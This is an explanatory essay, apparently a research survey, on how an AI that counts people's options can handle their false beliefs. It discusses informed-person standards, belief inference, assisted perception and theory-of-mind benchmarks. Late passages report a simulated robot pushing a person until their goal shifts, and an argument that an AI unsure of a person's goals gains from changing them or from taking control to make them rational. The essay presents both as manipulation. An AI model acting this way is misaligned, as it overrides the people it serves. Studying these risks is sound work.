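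B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability e. If I is 0 or less, the floor is 0. It rises with individual power, so an AI that increases people's power also increases the minimum that their goals reveal.

Each quantity can be large while the one to its left is zero, as the keypad door shows. Suppose someone is equally likely to want the door open or shut. If they are sure that 724 opens it and enter 111 to keep it shut, it stays shut whichever they want, so goal revelation is 0 even though empowerment in the AI's model is 1 bit. Now suppose they believe instead that 724 opens the door and 427 locks it. The door opens exactly when they want it shut, so they never get what they want. Goal revelation is still 1 bit, because an observer who knew about the mix-up could always tell what they wanted from what the door did.

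Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same two points with two examples involving assistants and interfaces, one with seven irrelevant switches and one with two swapped results. In the switch example, goal revelation is 0 when the AI leaves the switches free and blocks the goals. It is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals, when the AI does the opposite. Empowerment favors the useless switches by a margin that grows without limit as the number of switches or time steps increases.

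To compare the measures in situations not designed to separate them, they generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, with random probabilities, and each outcome was also a possible goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

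Goal revelation picked the same best state as empowerment in 57.8 percent of the environments, and the same best state as the floor in 41.8 percent. The disagreements were often small. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96 percent of the states in its environment. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that agreement is more likely in these environments because they contain no irrelevant options or swapped results. The simulated person also always took the action most likely to attain their goal, so the simulations don't test what false beliefs would do.

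They also derive a floor on goal revelation from records of what people did, using only how often people attained the goal they were pursuing and how many of the N goals an average outcome attained. Suppose there are four goals, people succeed 80 percent of the time, and each outcome attains one goal on average, so chance alone would give 25 percent. Goal revelation is then at least 0.96 bits out of a possible 2. Someone has to label which goal each person was pursuing. The result has to be read alongside the success rate, because people who reliably get the opposite of what they want also reveal their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this floor for monitoring but not for training, because an AI rewarded for the measurement would have a reason to corrupt it.

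The AI can't calculate individual power from records alone, because it depends on what people would do if they had goals they may never have had. The AI has to predict this with its model of their behaviour. The inequalities hold for any such model, but they apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. If the model predicts that someone would enter 427 when they would really enter 724, the AI calculates a floor of 1 bit for a person whose true figure is 0.

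## Would a better-informed version of the person be a sounder standard?

The combined count gives the uninformed person at the keypad about 0 bits, although they need to learn only one fact to open the door. An AI could instead count what that person could do if they were better informed, though "better informed" can mean several things. This sounds more respectful than using the AI's own model, because the standard is still the person and their false beliefs no longer distort it.

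### Correcting the world, the knowledge or the reasoning

An AI can correct the dynamics, the person's knowledge or the person's decision-making. Suppose someone wants to get through the keypad door, has one attempt and doesn't know the code. They are also careless, and even when they know a code, they mistype it one time in five.

| Who acts, with the true dynamics deciding the result | Chance that the door opens |
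|---|---|
| The person as they are | 0.1% |
| The same person, told every relevant fact | 80% |
| A perfectly rational agent who knows only what the person knows | 0.1% |
| A perfectly rational agent who knows every relevant fact | 100% |

Perfect rationality here means always taking the action most likely to succeed, which rules out slips. But a perfect reasoner who doesn't know the code does no better than the person.

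Channel capacity already assumes a perfect agent, whichever dynamics the AI uses, because it takes the maximum over every p(a) rather than using what the person would do. In the AI's model of the keypad, reaching that maximum requires someone who can enter 427 whenever they choose. A careless person's slips would lower the capacity, from 1 bit to 0.62 bits, only if the designers treated the code the person means to enter as the action and put the slips into the dynamics.

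The p(a) that achieves the maximum isn't itself a rational plan. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that someone pursuing a goal tends towards one definite action, while maximising information requires randomising. Capacity is connected to rationality because it measures what a flawless agent could do with the channel. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* makes this connection precise for a single choice. If every outcome counts as a goal, ζ = 1, and the person is perfectly rational, then empowerment is never greater than individual power, but for a real person it can be much greater.

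### What people would want if they knew more

Philosophers have long studied the fully informed person, mostly to define what is good for someone. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, notes that people often want things out of ignorance. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make it worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie and his surroundings and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so Railton concludes that clear liquids are good for him.

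Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, not what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, because the two have different needs. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times. A fully informed version of this person would already know the times and have no wish to look them up, but could still advise the real person to do so.

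Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". People's outlooks change, so each person has many informed versions, who may give conflicting advice. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can spoil a person's judgment of another. An informed version could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive them mad. An informed version used to perfection might also conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

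Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people may not care what their advisor wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The advisor needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, but a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic advisor wants. Norlin notes that Rosati's objections apply to an advisor who knows everything, and that she might accept one who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Philosophers still debate Railton's account. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that it can achieve all its goals.

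Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a related standard for a very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. The proposed AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

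Yudkowsky calls the gap between the present person and the extrapolated one "distance". It is short if the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, medium if they would need long education and argument, and long if they would find it incomprehensible.

### From wants to abilities

An AI can act on what a person would want if informed, even if the person stays ignorant. For example, it can hand Fred box B, and he gets his diamond. But the abilities Fred would have if informed don't help him while he is ignorant, because he has to use them himself. If he must pick a box and nobody tells him anything, he takes A and gets nothing, even though an informed Fred would have picked B.

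Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, recounts a similar objection about an uneducated labourer. The labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems, but that self's wish to work on a hard problem has little bearing on what is good for the labourer. Using the informed self to judge the labourer's abilities is an even plainer mistake, because the labourer can't prove the theorems.

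One objection to idealizing people's wants largely doesn't apply to their abilities. David Enoch asks why someone who thinks that desires determine a person's good would want to correct those desires. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Enoch compares this to improving a watch, where changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. Sobel replies that information shows people what their options would really be like, much as cleansing the palate helps someone find out which ice cream they prefer. We don't need this defence for the keypad, because whether 427 opens the door doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants. Correcting a belief about the code is therefore like fixing a watch.

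Sobel's problem of comparing lives also matters less, since an AI that counts options needn't decide which life is best. But the point about incompatible experiences also applies to know-how. Someone with ten free years could perhaps become a surgeon or a concert violinist, but probably not both. A fully informed version with both kinds of know-how would have options that don't exist together in any of the person's real futures.

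### The keypad and the stairs

By this standard, a person at the keypad who doesn't know the code has 1 bit of empowerment, because a version of them who knew it could open the door or leave it shut. As with the AI's own model, telling them the code doesn't raise this figure, so the person may stay outside, credited with an option that only the better-informed version could use.

The toddler on the landing fares worse under this standard. A toddler who fully understood the stairs would never crawl over the edge, so a fence would only reduce their options, as it does for a careful adult. An AI that counted this imaginary toddler's options would remove the fence, and the real toddler might fall.

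Railton's form of the question gives a better answer. It asks what the informed version would want for the actual toddler, and they would surely want a fence. But understanding what a broken neck would do to the next seventy years takes concepts that toddlers don't have, so the informed version is in effect an adult whom the child might become.

The child could grow into many different adults, who might disagree about the fence even if they all knew every fact about stairs. One who grew up climbing trees might think it should have been removed by the age of three, while one who was badly hurt as a child might have kept it until six. They would probably agree about a one-year-old, but as the child got older, their advice would conflict in the way Sobel described.

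Yudkowsky's idea of distance separates the two cases well. The person at the keypad would accept the code as soon as they tried it, while the toddler couldn't follow the explanation. He thinks people helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and mentions parents and children as a dangerous exception that society recognises.

### Who does the informing

Nobody knows the true dynamics, so they can't be given to the imaginary person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, appeals to what people would want if they "knew everything the AI knew". In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky describes how this could work. The AI models how a person decides, separates what they value from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its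 own and runs the model again. With the AI's beliefs, a person about to drink bleach thinking it is water would choose water instead.

That works if the AI is right about the glass, but it defines "fully informed" as agreeing with the AI. When the AI replaces a person's beliefs about what their actions do with its own, the number of options it counts for them is the number in its own model, except for the effect of any slips it still predicts they will make.

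In the footbridge example, the walker knows the repaired bridge is sound, but the AI believes it is rotten. The AI's "informed" version of the walker therefore believes it is rotten. The AI can then tell the real walker that they would stay off the bridge if they knew the facts. That claim is harder to dispute than a plain statement that the bridge is rotten, but it rests on the same evidence.

Yudkowsky sees a version of this danger among people, who extrapolate unreliably and are too ready to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", but he doesn't extend this rule to a powerful AI. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him about a fatal wish but grants it when he insists. So he might not treat the walker's objection as decisive either.

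According to Arbital, the scheme is too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, partly because even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and depends on values.

### Keeping the idealization modest

An AI could keep several models instead of giving the person its best guess. Yudkowsky wants it to leave options open where people's future decisions are unpredictable, and to call a programmer instead of guessing when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that if the extrapolation could have several outcomes, the AI should not "try to decide itself". The post co-written by crazy88 suggests simulating versions of a person from different starting times and letting them vote and trade. This would let Sobel's conflicting advisors reach a decision, though the post says an advisor might still be biased against ordinary lives.

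Uncertainty would give the AI a reason to test the footbridge with a heavy weight before putting up a barrier. If the AI is certain that the bridge is rotten, testing it seems pointless. But if the AI gives a 15 percent chance that the bridge is sound, and a sound bridge would add 1 bit by putting the other bank within reach, then a safe and conclusive test is worth 0.15 bits on average.

This works only if the AI takes the correct model seriously. Yudkowsky also thinks an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. That rule is sensible when the danger is a ruined future for humanity, but at the footbridge it would favour the barrier.

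Another approach limits the idealization to steps that the person would accept. Shemmer imagines someone whose informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The informed self wants the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has no good reason to. Shemmer therefore rules out advice that the actual person couldn't reasonably accept even in principle. The person doesn't have to understand the reasons, as long as someone they reasonably trust could. He argues that the resulting account of well-being conflicts with ordinary intuitions, but this conflict is less of a problem for an AI that only counts abilities.

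With this limit, the AI can give the imaginary person the keypad code, and a parent could accept the fence for the toddler. It can't tell the imaginary walker that the bridge is rotten, because the real walker knows about yesterday's repairs and has good reason to reject that claim. The limit is less useful when someone is stubborn and wrong. The AI also has to predict what people would accept, unless it asks them.

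A change in belief can be unacceptable even if each step towards it is acceptable. Railton suggests that a large change in belief can be made up of many small ones if their order doesn't matter in the end, which he admits is "a big 'if'". If the order does matter, an AI that chooses the order may also be able to choose what the person ends up believing.

The AI could also give the real person credit for the informed person's options only to the extent that they are likely to become informed soon. For the keypad, the credit could be the chance that they learn the code, multiplied by 0.99 for each step it takes. The table ignores lucky guesses.

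| How the person might learn the code | Chance | Steps | Credit on the path | Credit if the AI assumes full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tells them | 100% | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| They look for it in an old manual | 30% | 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| They have no way to learn it | 0% | – | 0 | 1 |

Scoring the path gives the AI a reason to inform the person, which it would lack if the person were assumed to know everything already. This is close to Railton's approach, since knowledge of the facts determines the assessment but the assessment is of the actual person. In practice, it extends the combined count over time, using a world model that includes how people learn.

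It also protects the toddler without relying on an imagined adult version of the child. A toddler who dies on the stairs never learns to use them, so the fence preserves the child's chance to learn. As the child learns and a fall becomes less likely, the fence does less good and the AI has a reason to remove it. The AI also treats becoming a surgeon and becoming a violinist as separate futures, and no longer credits one person with the abilities of both.

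Like the combined count, this method doesn't correct the AI's own errors, so an AI that is sure of the wrong code would still count the person's coming to believe it as learning. The method could give credit for a belief only after the person has checked it, such as by trying the code. That would catch the error at a keypad that allows several attempts, but people can't safely check every belief by acting on it. For example, the walker who tries a rotten bridge may die.

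## Can an AI learn what a person believes about the world?

An AI can use a person's beliefs in any of these counts only if it can find out what they are. People rarely say how they think things work, and often couldn't if asked. Someone who brakes too late on an icy road may never have put into words how far they expected the car to slide. But their braking is evidence of that expectation, if we assume that braking when they did would have made sense on the road they imagined.

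Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine turn this assumption into a method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. The AI looks for the dynamics under which the person's actions would have been nearly the best available. It takes these to be the person's internal dynamics model, which may differ from the real dynamics.

### Working back from actions to beliefs

The AI begins with tasks whose reward function R it already knows. Let T be the dynamics the person believes in. The value of each action, as the person sees it, is then

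Q(s, a) = E over s′ from T of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all actions. This is the soft Bellman equation. It is "soft" because V is a smoothed version of the highest Q, which suits someone who usually, but not always, picks the best action. The person is Boltzmann-rational:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Any guess about T therefore implies a Q, and Q implies how likely each action is. Inverse soft Q-learning searches for the T that makes the observed actions most likely. In practice, the AI adjusts T and Q together, with a penalty for violating the soft Bellman equation.

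Suppose the AI asks someone to open the keypad door, and they enter 724. It then asks them to leave the door shut, and they enter 111. Both choices make sense if they believe that 724 opens the door, but the first was a mistake if they know that the code is 427.

Often several beliefs fit the same actions. Someone who presses "left" on the way to a target may think that "left" moves them down a square, or that it takes them straight to the target. Watching them head for other targets helps, because a single T has to explain all the routes. The researchers also try restricting T with an "action intent" prior:

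T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) f(a_int | s, a)

Here f(a_int | a) is the probability that someone who takes action a expects the result that a_int really has. For the person who is sure of 724, f(427 | 724) is 1. The AI then has to learn only which actions the person has mixed up. The prior excludes belief in results that no available action can produce, so it couldn't describe someone who thinks 1,000 codes open 1,000 different rooms.

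Once the AI has learned T, it can help with a new task without knowing what the task is. When the person takes action aᴴ, the AI carries out

a* = argmin over a of KL( T(s′ | s, aᴴ) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In other words, it chooses the real action whose result best matches what the person expected. The person enters 724, expecting the door to open, and the AI enters 427. The researchers call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer.

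The first tests used simulated people whose beliefs the researchers had chosen. In one test, a simulated person had mixed up the four direction keys in a 7 × 7 grid. The method recovered the mix-up well when it was the same everywhere and less well when it varied across the grid, and it became more accurate with more targets. The action intent prior helped with the uniform mix-up but had varying effects when the mix-up varied across the grid. In another test, a simulated person steered an object as if it had no inertia, so the object swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The method recovered this belief correctly, and with the AI's help the person tended to steer directly to the target.

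### What Lunar Lander players seemed to believe

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the game in which Du and colleagues tested their empowerment bonus. Each played 45 rounds with the AI's help and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. The AI learned from the unassisted play of earlier participants. After each person finished, the researchers checked that a model fitted only to that person's play gave the same result.

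The players steered as if gravity were weaker than it was. The dynamics that best explained their play were those of a slower game, in which forces are smaller and there is more time to react. With the AI's help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. The lander's average speed fell by 30 percent, and the players went from 18 to 84 actions per minute, which let them steady the craft by switching quickly between thrusters. They also rated several statements on a seven-point scale:

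| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |

Every difference was significant except the one for "my actions were carried out." Without help, the game had executed every command exactly, but most players didn't feel that it did what they intended. Its behavior felt closer to what they intended once the AI started replacing their commands.

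The study is good evidence that the fitted model is useful, but weaker evidence that it describes what players believed. A slower lander is easier for anyone with ordinary reactions, and the study didn't include an assistant that simply slowed the lander down. The researchers also point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to use. This distinction hardly matters for predicting what a player will do, but it does matter when the AI is deciding whether to explain the physics, because an explanation won't help a player who already knows the physics and can't keep up.

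The study also tests assistance, not an option-counting objective. The AI never calculated how many landing sites a player could reach, though the fitted T could provide the predictions of behaviour that the combined count would need.

Researchers can check inferred beliefs against real ones by planting a false belief. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, did this with teams of three who searched a collapsed building for victims in Minecraft. Players could leave numbered markers by the doors. In two players' instructions, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "victim here". The third player's instructions had the two meanings swapped, and nobody told the players that their instructions might differ.

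An AI watched which markers each player placed and whether they had just seen a victim. It identified the player with the swapped instructions in 65 percent of 52 missions, where guessing would give 33 percent. On 12 further missions, it was right only 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for human observers. The task was much easier because the AI knew the two possible sets of instructions and that exactly one player had the odd set. It still made mistakes when players hardly used the markers or used them for something else, such as marking rooms full of rubble.

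The lander method can in principle consider many more beliefs, but the models it fitted in the continuous tasks were very small. The paper puts the limit at seven parameters, though its model of the sliding object has eight. A model of a person's beliefs about their kitchen would need far more. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed and that the AI knows the real dynamics and the reward for every training task.

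### When the goal is unknown too

To learn a person's beliefs from their actions, an AI has to know the person's reward, or what they want, at least some of the time. This is awkward for an AI that counts options, because the point of counting options was to avoid working out what people want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why an AI can't work out everything from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, such as the one that produces the policy whatever the reward.

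At the keypad, for example, someone enters 724 and the door stays shut. Each row of the table explains this.

| What they want | Which code they think opens the door | How they choose | Could they get in if they wanted to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get in | 724 | Sensibly | No |
| To stay out | 427 | Sensibly | Yes |
| To stay out | 724 | They always do what serves their goal worst | Almost never |
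| To enter their favourite number | 427 | Sensibly | Yes |

Counting options requires the information in the last column, which a single action doesn't determine. Seeing more actions would rule out some of these explanations, but more than one would always remain. This is true even if the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that they are perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do. Both count as simple because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself.

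A realistic explanation has to include much more detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to reproduce such differences. Even then, a preference for simplicity can't distinguish this explanation from one in which the person wants the exact opposite and always chooses as badly as possible, because reversing both the planner and the desires takes hardly any extra code.

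A poker example shows how different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same action. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and she stays in even though Bob is betting confidently. She may want to win money and believe that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence to mean that he does have them. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help show which explanation is right, but only if we assume that her goals and way of reasoning stay the same.

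Learning beliefs may still be possible despite this result, since people judge each other's beliefs and goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which an AI would also need and can't get from observation alone. The lander method makes strong assumptions of this kind, since it takes the reward as given and treats the person as nearly rational within their own beliefs. In the lander study, learning the dynamics usually became too difficult when the rewards were unknown. In the study's simulations, a method that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first.

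Asking people what they believe has the same problem in principle, because an answer is also behaviour. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is much weaker than the assumption that they steer a spacecraft nearly optimally.

### Changing what people see

With internal-to-real transfer, the person stays wrong about the world and the AI compensates. An AI that has a model of the person's beliefs can also try to correct them. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, do this for beliefs about the current state, such as where the person is or how far a craft is tilting. Let b be the AI's probabilities for the state and bᴴ its prediction of the person's probabilities after they see an observation o. The AI shows them

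o* = argmin over o of KL( b(s) ‖ bᴴ(s | o) )

The AI learns how people form beliefs by watching them act, asking afterwards what they were trying to do, and looking for beliefs that would make their actions sensible. It therefore needs to know a person's goal during training, but not when it is helping them.

Twelve people tried four tasks:

- They identified handwritten digits while seeing only one row of pixels at a time. When the AI chose the order of the rows, they were right 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for a random order.
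- They drove a car in a video game with a delayed picture. The AI showed its prediction of the current view, and they stayed on the road significantly better.
- They found their way through a grid using messages about nearby objects, but some objects were missing from their map. The AI learned that messages about those objects didn't help and stopped sending them, and people reached the goal significantly faster.
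- They kept a lunar lander level with the help of a tilt indicator. The AI exaggerated the tilt by a different amount for each player, and the lander tilted significantly less.

Everyone played the lander task without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although Reddy and colleagues point to a sharp change when the help began. They also couldn't tell whether people's beliefs had become more accurate, because they measured only performance. They could measure beliefs in a simulated house, where the probability that a simulated person gave to their own true position rose from about 18 to 49 percent (geometric mean). The simulated person also reached the goal every time, up from 73 percent of the time.

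The tilt indicator complicates the rule against lying discussed earlier. If a player reads every tilt as half its true size, the AI can show 20 degrees when the lander is tilting by 10, and the player will correctly believe it is tilting by 10. But if the AI is wrong about how the player reads tilts, the same display creates a false belief. Like a penalty on false beliefs, the method moves people towards the AI's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are right.

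### Changing how people learn

People also learn from experience, so a robot can influence what they come to believe through what it does around them. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, drop the assumption of fixed beliefs. They let θᴴ stand for what the person currently believes and train a neural network to predict how θᴴ changes after each thing the person sees. The robot then plans with this network and receives the reward

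r = −‖θᴴ − θ*‖² − ‖u − uᴴ‖²

where θ* is the truth according to the robot, uᴴ is the person's command and u is the movement that the robot actually makes. The first term rewards the robot for correcting the person, and the second discourages it from interfering.

Ten people steered a robot arm around a diamond-shaped path by pointing a finger. The researchers had biased the arm's movements in one direction. When the robot was teaching, it exaggerated this bias at first to make it easier to learn. People's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones with the teaching robot than when they practised alone. They didn't notice any improvement in their control or understanding, perhaps because each trial lasted only about a minute. The robot contributed half of every movement throughout the teaching condition, so the study doesn't show how well people would have steered afterwards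 without its help.

In simulations, Tian and colleagues used the same mathematics to change what people want. A simulated person steered an object towards one of three trays without noticing that only one had enough room. The robot was rewarded for getting the object into the right tray with little interference, and earned nothing for changing the person's mind. But a robot that could predict how the person would learn pushed hard early on, until the person wanted the right tray, and then had less to do. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed pushed less, without success, and eventually let the person have their way.

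This example helps to separate correction, which gives people accurate information and leaves the decision to them, from manipulation, which gets the desired behaviour whether or not there is a good reason for it. If the robot had told the person that the other trays were full, they would have changed their plan because of a fact they could check by looking at the trays. Pushing the arm until the person's preference shifts would work just as well if the robot favoured a tray for no good reason.

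A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the AI explained what it was doing. Someone who learns that the AI has been telling them their trains leave earlier than they do will stop believing the times it gives. A player who learns that the tilt indicator exaggerates can still use it, much as drivers use side mirrors that carry a warning about distance.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a more formal test. An AI overrides a person's goals if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves those goals badly. The test allows an informative advertisement but not a manipulative one. But the AI has to know the person's goals to apply it. The test also has no neutral starting point, because leaving people as imperfect as they already are counts as overriding them, so the AI could justify taking control to make them more rational. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the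 test leaves out ideas such as "mental integrity".

They also show why an AI that is unsure of someone's goals may want to change those goals. Suppose the person achieves 60 percent of what they could by their own standards. The AI could get them to pursue something trivially easy instead. They would achieve the new goal completely and still achieve 59 percent by their original standards. If the AI thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the new goal is what the person really wants after the change, it expects 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.59 ≈ 0.61 from making the change. Because this is slightly more than 0.60, the AI changes the person's goal.

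Even honest correction can be unwelcome if it is constant. In *MindHelper* (2026), a test for household robots, the robot should stay silent about a person's false belief until the belief interferes with what they are doing. In one example, David can't find the apple because he is wrong about where it is, so the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. The rule makes sense for errors that interfere with what people are doing, but it doesn't help with options they never look for, such as the library's telescopes.

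### What language models do with false beliefs

In the classic false-belief test, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, the object is moved, and the test-taker must say where the character thinks it is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 solved about as many such puzzles as six-year-olds do, while the older GPT-3.5 could fail after small changes, such as making an opaque bag transparent. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which larger models tended to be more sensitive to what a character knows.

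Predicting what someone will do is a further step beyond identifying what they believe, and the combined count depends on it. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests the two abilities separately. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave this test to three fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B identified what the character knew or believed 99.4 percent of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9 percent of the time, when guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50 percent. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2 percent, so much of the problem was a failure to use what it had already worked out.

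Larger models have a milder version of the problem. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a false belief. In one, a program reports a missing package and the user asks the AI to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong Python environment. The table gives scores out of 100 for the solutions, averaged over the four subject areas.

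| Model | Asked only to help | Asked to infer the user's beliefs and background first | The same, with ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |

These scores are probably out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but the pattern is still informative. GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 26.0 when asked to reason step by step with no mention of the user's beliefs, so the improvement didn't come just from thinking longer. The conversations helped even more, probably because they contained more evidence about the user. However, an AI model wrote the users' beliefs, and they may be tidier than real ones.

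Ruan and colleagues judged about 47 percent of users' instructions in real coding sessions to be incomplete or incorrect. The AI recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1 percent of those cases. More often it followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models sharing a simulated house can act on what the others know. Each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered 45.0 percent of the questions about what the others knew. The researchers had checked that agents could complete every task when they shared all the information, so the difficulty came from not knowing what the others knew.

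That zero looks worse than it is, because the researchers generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39.2 percent of attempts but passed only 27.5 percent of the questions, so models don't always describe beliefs better than they act on them. The other agents were also AI models, not people.

These tests mostly concern one or two beliefs at a time, but counting a person's options requires knowing what they think each possible action would do, including actions they have never tried. Mistakes about these beliefs could do real harm. When Ruan and colleagues gave AI models a different user's beliefs and background, the average quality of the solutions fell for every model tested.
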